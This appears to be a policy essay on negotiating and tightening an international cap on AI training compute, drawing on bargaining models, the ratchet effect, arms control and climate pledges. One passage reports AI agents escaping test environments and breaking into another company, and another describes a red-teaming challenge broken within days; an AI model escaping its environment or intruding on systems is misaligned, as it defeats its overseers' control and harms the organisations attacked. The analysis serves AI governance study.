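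The history of arms control also gives the model some support. In the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, it and the United States did little serious bargaining. Once satellites made it possible to count missiles from above, the main obstacle in the talks that led to the SALT I agreement of 1972 was who would give way on which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

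Fearon also finds that states agree sooner when the benefits of cooperating last only a limited time. A cap meant to buy four or five years should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, because a state that accepts an unfavorable initial cap gives up less.

### What governments have endorsed

No government appears to have publicly endorsed a numerical cap on training compute, whether fixed or falling. The compute thresholds in European and Californian law trigger duties but do not limit compute. The proposed caps all come from researchers and campaigners.

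The American government has taken a different approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

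The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His request leaves open whether the framework would limit training.

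China regulates AI more extensively than any other country, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and requires developers to register and test their models. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither proposal would limit compute. A single cap for every country might be compatible with the principle of equal rights, but China could object that letting American companies keep their larger existing models would violate it.

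### Reasons to refuse

An American president who accepted the cap would give up the country's clearest advantage over China when that advantage seemed to be growing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. An adviser could argue against this in almost the same way that John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, argued about nuclear weapons in a June 1955 memo. Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever, and that this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads the memo as a decision to hold out, despite the cost of the arms race, in the belief that the other side would have to give way first.

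The United States may also have an alternative to a treaty. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, argues that the United States is the only country able to produce a frontier model and could therefore slow down alone. Parrack similarly thinks it could stay ahead while limiting its companies' research compute to about twice China's, and use the remaining compute for safety, security and ordinary products. An American government could reverse either policy without China's agreement. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, though a government may still consider a short lead safer than a rival's promise.

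China would have to accept a ceiling while it was behind, after a month in which the United States cut China's access to chips and models. If China's leaders expect more electricity and better domestic chips to narrow the gap, they have a reason to wait. They might also suspect that the United States would accept only a cap that favoured its own secret methods. If the United States asked for a limit on effective compute instead, China would have to show its methods to foreign inspectors.

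Fearon's model assumes that both states prefer either agreement to no agreement. If one government would rather race, no starting cap or yearly rate of reduction will produce a deal. No cap has been officially proposed, which is consistent with at least one government preferring to race, but governments may also be avoiding the subject because they doubt that anyone could enforce a cap.

### What a shared fear could change

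A lead in AI is valuable only to a state that can control what it builds. If both governments believed that their *own* most capable models might escape their control, they would have less reason to cheat or to care about a tenfold difference in the starting cap, and going without an agreement would seem much worse. In Fearon's example, halving the difference between the two agreements and doubling what each state loses by going without one reduces the expected delay from a year to about three months.

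Events in 2026 have given them some reason to think this way. Parrack reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. Before a meeting between the United States and China planned for September, the Center for American Progress argued that AI control lacks time, not chips, energy or money, and that the two countries could help create that time. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes how a government that suddenly recognised such a danger might consider a treaty with China that had seemed politically impossible.

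AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working in companies and data centres could make a prohibited training run extremely difficult to hide. On this view, the main obstacle to a deal between governments is political will, which can change faster than technology.

The fear could not be mainly of the rival's AI, because that would give a government more reason to race. Both governments would also have to share the fear, because one that was alone in its alarm would be in a weak bargaining position. In the version of Fearon's model where neither side knows how much the other needs a deal, the state that can better tolerate having no deal holds out longer and gets its way. An alarmed government would therefore have a reason to hide its alarm, and each side could go on thinking that the other was unconcerned.

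Even states that share a fear may reach only a partial agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and the following year they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They had been negotiating since 1957 to ban all tests, but they could not agree on inspections. The limited ban was possible because each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory. A low compute cap would require inspectors inside data centres, so it is more like the full ban they failed to reach.

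## Can a promise to keep tightening be made credible?

If two rival governments agree on a first cap and let inspectors into their data centres, each can soon check that the other is complying by counting chips and reviewing what they are used for. A promise to keep lowering the cap is much harder to trust. It commits future governments to limits that nobody knows yet, and the states with the most efficient algorithms control much of the evidence needed to set them. A government that trusts the first cap but doubts later ones has reason to prepare from the start for the agreement to fail.

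### The ratchet effect

Economists studied a similar problem in planned economies, where planners often based next year's target partly on this year's output. Weitzman (1980) analysed this practice in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. A factory that does well one year earns a bigger reward but gets a harder target later, so its managers may hold back production.

In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole worked out when a firm would hide its ability. In their model, the planner doesn't know whether a firm is efficient and can't commit to next year's terms. An efficient firm that produces a lot earns more this year but reveals its efficiency, and the planner then sets terms that leave it no surplus next year. If it produces as little as an inefficient firm would, it earns less now but may keep a surplus later.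 It hides its ability when the later surplus, discounted to the present, is worth more than the income it gives up.

In the worked example, costs rise with the square of output, and the planner pays the bonus that would be best with full information. An efficient firm that is three times as productive as an inefficient one is then certain to reveal its efficiency only if it values next year less than two-thirds as much as this year. If it is only 1.5 times as productive, the threshold drops to one-third. Firms are therefore more likely to hide their efficiency when their advantage is small or when they place more value on the future.

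Suppose a technical body divides a compute cap by whatever efficiency gain the parties report. Two states train at a cap of 10^24 FLOP with equally good methods, and one discovers a method three times as efficient. The table shows the effective compute of each state's best model.

| What the discoverer does | Discoverer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the method and uses it unnoticed | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
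| Reports the gain but keeps the method secret | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Reports the gain, and the rival copies the method | 10^24 | 10^24 |

A discoverer that reports its finding always loses two-thirds of the effective compute it could have had. If the report also reveals how the method works, the discoverer loses its lead too.

Hiding a method also has drawbacks. Under MIRI's draft, monitors would see the code for any approved run, so a state might have to leave the method unused or try it only on small clusters. But it would face a looser cap in every later year and have a head start if the agreement collapsed. A government that expects a collapse would gain the most from hiding its methods, so doubts about later cuts can make the evidence for those cuts less reliable.

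Competition may weaken this effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which workers held back substantially when a single employer set their targets, but hardly at all when employers competed for them. AI companies compete for customers and staff, so they have reasons to show what their methods can do. But states bound by a universal cap have no rival regulator to turn to, and a government could order its companies to keep quiet about their methods.

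A schedule fixed in advance removes the motive to hide efficiency gains, because the cuts don't depend on what anyone reports. Freixas and colleagues show that their planner would always do at least as well by committing to future terms. They explain that planners rarely do so because they can change the terms at will, their successors may ignore them, and new information keeps arriving. A compute agreement has the same difficulty, since a schedule that isn't updated for new evidence soon drifts from its target.

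The hybrid of scheduled cuts and quarterly reviews is a reasonable compromise. If the technical body can vary routine cuts only between the rates suited to a g of 3 and a g of 10, hiding all progress for a year could leave the cap at most 3.3 times too high. Larger cuts after a breakthrough would still depend on somebody revealing it.

### Why methods are harder to check than chips

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could count chips, install cameras to check that they stay in place, and record what each one does. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the records leave too few unexplained chip-hours for a prohibited run, the state has complied.

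None of this would reveal a method that a state had discovered but not declared. A researcher can remember the idea for a better algorithm without writing it down, and the experiments behind it may have looked like ordinary permitted work. A state that discloses some methods may still be hiding others, and inspectors can't rule this out. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the main difficulties for verification, and think interviews and whistleblower protections could help check a wide range of claims. Both tools rely on people who know about the method and are willing to talk.

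The history of oil pollution from tankers suggests that rules work better when inspectors can see whether ships comply. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain ships without the right certificate, and detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day. By the same reasoning, a cap on raw operations is a better basis for later cuts than a limit that depends on each state's account of its own methods.

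### Deeper cuts need stronger enforcement

The tanker case comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), a reply to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom don't dispute this record, but they argue that states choose which treaties to sign and usually sign ones that require little, so compliance can be high because the terms are easy.

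Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. To sustain a 5 percent reduction, each must be ready to punish cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Deeper reductions require longer punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the agreement. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent.

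One study finds few demanding arms agreements without enforcement before the Soviet Union's decline. The SALT II agreement of 1979, for example, would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 percent. The study also cites research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized CFC cuts that producers were already prepared to make. If so, the Protocol is good evidence that a review can tighten a limit quickly, but weaker evidence that states will accept cuts they would not otherwise make.

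As a compute cap falls, a cheater can gain a larger advantage each year, even if the capability the cap permits stays the same. Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP when the largest training runs would otherwise use 10^26. A cheater could then train a model with 100 times the effective compute the cap allows. If the largest runs would have kept growing fourfold a year and the cap is cut to a third each year, the ratio reaches 1,200 after one year and 14,400 after two. If the agreement also stops the growth in computing power, the ratio rises only to 300 and then 900. The punishment that deterred cheating in the first year may therefore be too weak in the third.

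Downs and colleagues accept that deep cuts can last with little enforcement if states come to want them for their own sake, but they doubt that negotiators know how to bring about that change.

### What happened to the Paris pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on a promise to keep tightening. Every five years, each country submits a new pledge on greenhouse gas emissions, which is supposed to be stronger than its last. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for a weak or late pledge.

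Climate pledges for 2035 were due by 10 February 2025. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline, and those that missed it produced 83 percent of global emissions (Dunne, *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, 2025). By September 2025, 64 had submitted or announced a pledge (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2025). Countries could also have strengthened their 2030 targets, but only 13 had updated them, and those 13 produced less than 1 percent of emissions.

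Most countries eventually submitted pledges. A UN report on pledges received from 154 countries by August 2026 finds that they would cut global emissions by 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent if countries also met their conditional targets, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60 percent from 2019 levels, and staying below 2°C would require 37 percent. The estimate had been 10 percent a year earlier, and it fell partly because the United States left the agreement for the second time.

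UNEP's own assessment is less bleak, but it still puts the pledged cut at only 11 to 15 percent below 2025 levels, when even the path that overshoots 1.5°C by the least would require 45 percent (Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, 2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) calculates that meeting governments' 2030 and 2035 targets would lead to 2.6°C of warming by 2100, the same as before this round of pledges.

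A compute cap would be easier to administer in some ways, because it would affect a few dozen developers instead of whole economies. But the record of the Paris Agreement gives clear reason to avoid an agreement in which states promise to propose their own cuts later.

### Short terms and shared evidence

States may accept cuts more readily if they can renegotiate after seeing how the first ones work. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) modelled states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains. The greater this uncertainty, the more they benefit from a short agreement followed by renegotiation. But renegotiation is worth less when outcomes are noisy, because the parties can't tell which results came from the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the model, since it had an initial term of 25 years with review conferences during that time.

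Neither side knows whom the cuts to a compute cap will favour, which is a reason to keep the agreement's term short. But measurements of algorithmic progress are noisy, and it could take a year or two of them to tell whether progress had sped up. A term much shorter than two years would therefore end before the parties had learned enough to renegotiate sensibly.

Both sides should also see the same evidence. If only the technical body or the leading state knows how g was estimated, the other state will suspect that the estimate favours its rival. The parties could share measured efficiency gains without sharing the methods behind them, and test declared methods in a data centre they both trust. They could also reward disclosure. In Freixas and colleagues' model, the planner can sometimes get an efficient firm to reveal that it is efficient by paying a higher bonus in the first year. Similarly,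 a state that reported a breakthrough might get more computing time for permitted medical research.

Better information can also drive a party out of an agreement. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that favour one party, when nobody knows at first which one it is and either can leave at any time. A party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. Vaguer terms slow this learning and make the agreement last longer. Shared efficiency data could similarly show a government that each cut was leaving it further behind. It would be better to agree at the start how to compensate a state that the cuts turn out to hurt than to keep the data secret, because that government would then have no reason to believe the numbers.

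### Cuts that apply unless the parties block them

Trade law has a precedent for making the stricter outcome the default. Under the GATT trade agreement, either party to a dispute could veto a ruling or a request to retaliate, and states used authorised sanctions only once. When the World Trade Organization replaced the GATT in 1995, rulings took effect unless every member rejected them. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of that time without this change.

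The United States later obstructed the system in another way, by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body. After that body stopped functioning in December 2019, a losing state could stall a ruling by appealing. A compute agreement with automatic cuts would need to prevent similar obstruction of the body that measures progress and hears disputes. If a state refused to appoint inspectors or approve a budget, for instance, the existing staff and funding should continue.

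### Leaving the agreement

Automatic cuts don't bind a state that leaves the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed how comparable treaties handle withdrawal. Several allow a state to withdraw after "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, usually with three to twelve months' notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members don't recognise that withdrawal. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol.

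Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from a compute agreement. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

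The calculation assumes a limit near the size of current frontier runs. At MIRI's much lower cap, an outside country would need only about a thousand H100s and could be ready sooner. A departing member may already have the chips it needs. A site like Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks once the notice period ended. A notice period is therefore useful mainly if inspectors stay until it ends and the other members have already agreed how to respond.

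### Should the cap have an end date?

An agreement with no end date might seem the most credible, because no party can wait for it to expire. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a treaty with no provision for termination or withdrawal binds its parties until all agree to end it, with narrow exceptions.

A legal duty to keep tightening the cap doesn't make the promise believable. If the cap keeps falling while research continues, within a few years it reaches a level that inspectors can't enforce. Every government can foresee this, so none will expect the others to obey the last cuts. A state that comes to regret a permanent agreement also has no lawful way out, and may cheat instead. A promise to cut for three years and then review the results requires less trust, and governments can more plausibly keep it.

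Finke compares several ways an agreement could end or relax, judging each by how well it tracks the real danger, how easily the parties could verify it, how much freedom it leaves them, and whether it has worked before.

| Basis for ending or relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
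| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Of the possible conditions for relaxing the limit, progress in safety tracks the danger best but is hard to define. Finke discusses a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too early. If the condition were instead based on incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident.

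Because nobody can yet write good conditions for relaxing the limit, Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose some. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

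The main objection to an end date is that it encourages developers to prepare for a race, as Finke acknowledges. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could use the last years to stockpile chips, data and untested methods. Enforcement would also weaken as the date approached, because a cheater would have less future cooperation to lose. In Downs and colleagues' tariff example, even a 5 percent reduction requires the threat of two periods of punishment, which would not be credible with only one period left.

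If a falling cap lapsed, effective compute could jump by a worrying amount. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. If it then lapsed and a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, that model would have over 24,000 times as much effective compute as the best model allowed the day before. It would also have 243 times as much as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the agreement, if algorithmic efficiency had kept tripling each year.

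The parties could avoid most of this jump by setting a date to decide the cap's future instead of a date when it expires. If they failed to agree, the cap would stay where it was while they kept negotiating, and any relaxation would happen in steps. Finke also expects the cap to rise gradually. Raising it tenfold every six months, for example, would spread a 24,000-fold increase over a little more than two years and let the parties stop if a new model proved dangerous. A state could still withdraw, so this design can't prevent a race, but the race would start with a public decision to leave rather than on a date everyone had been preparing for.
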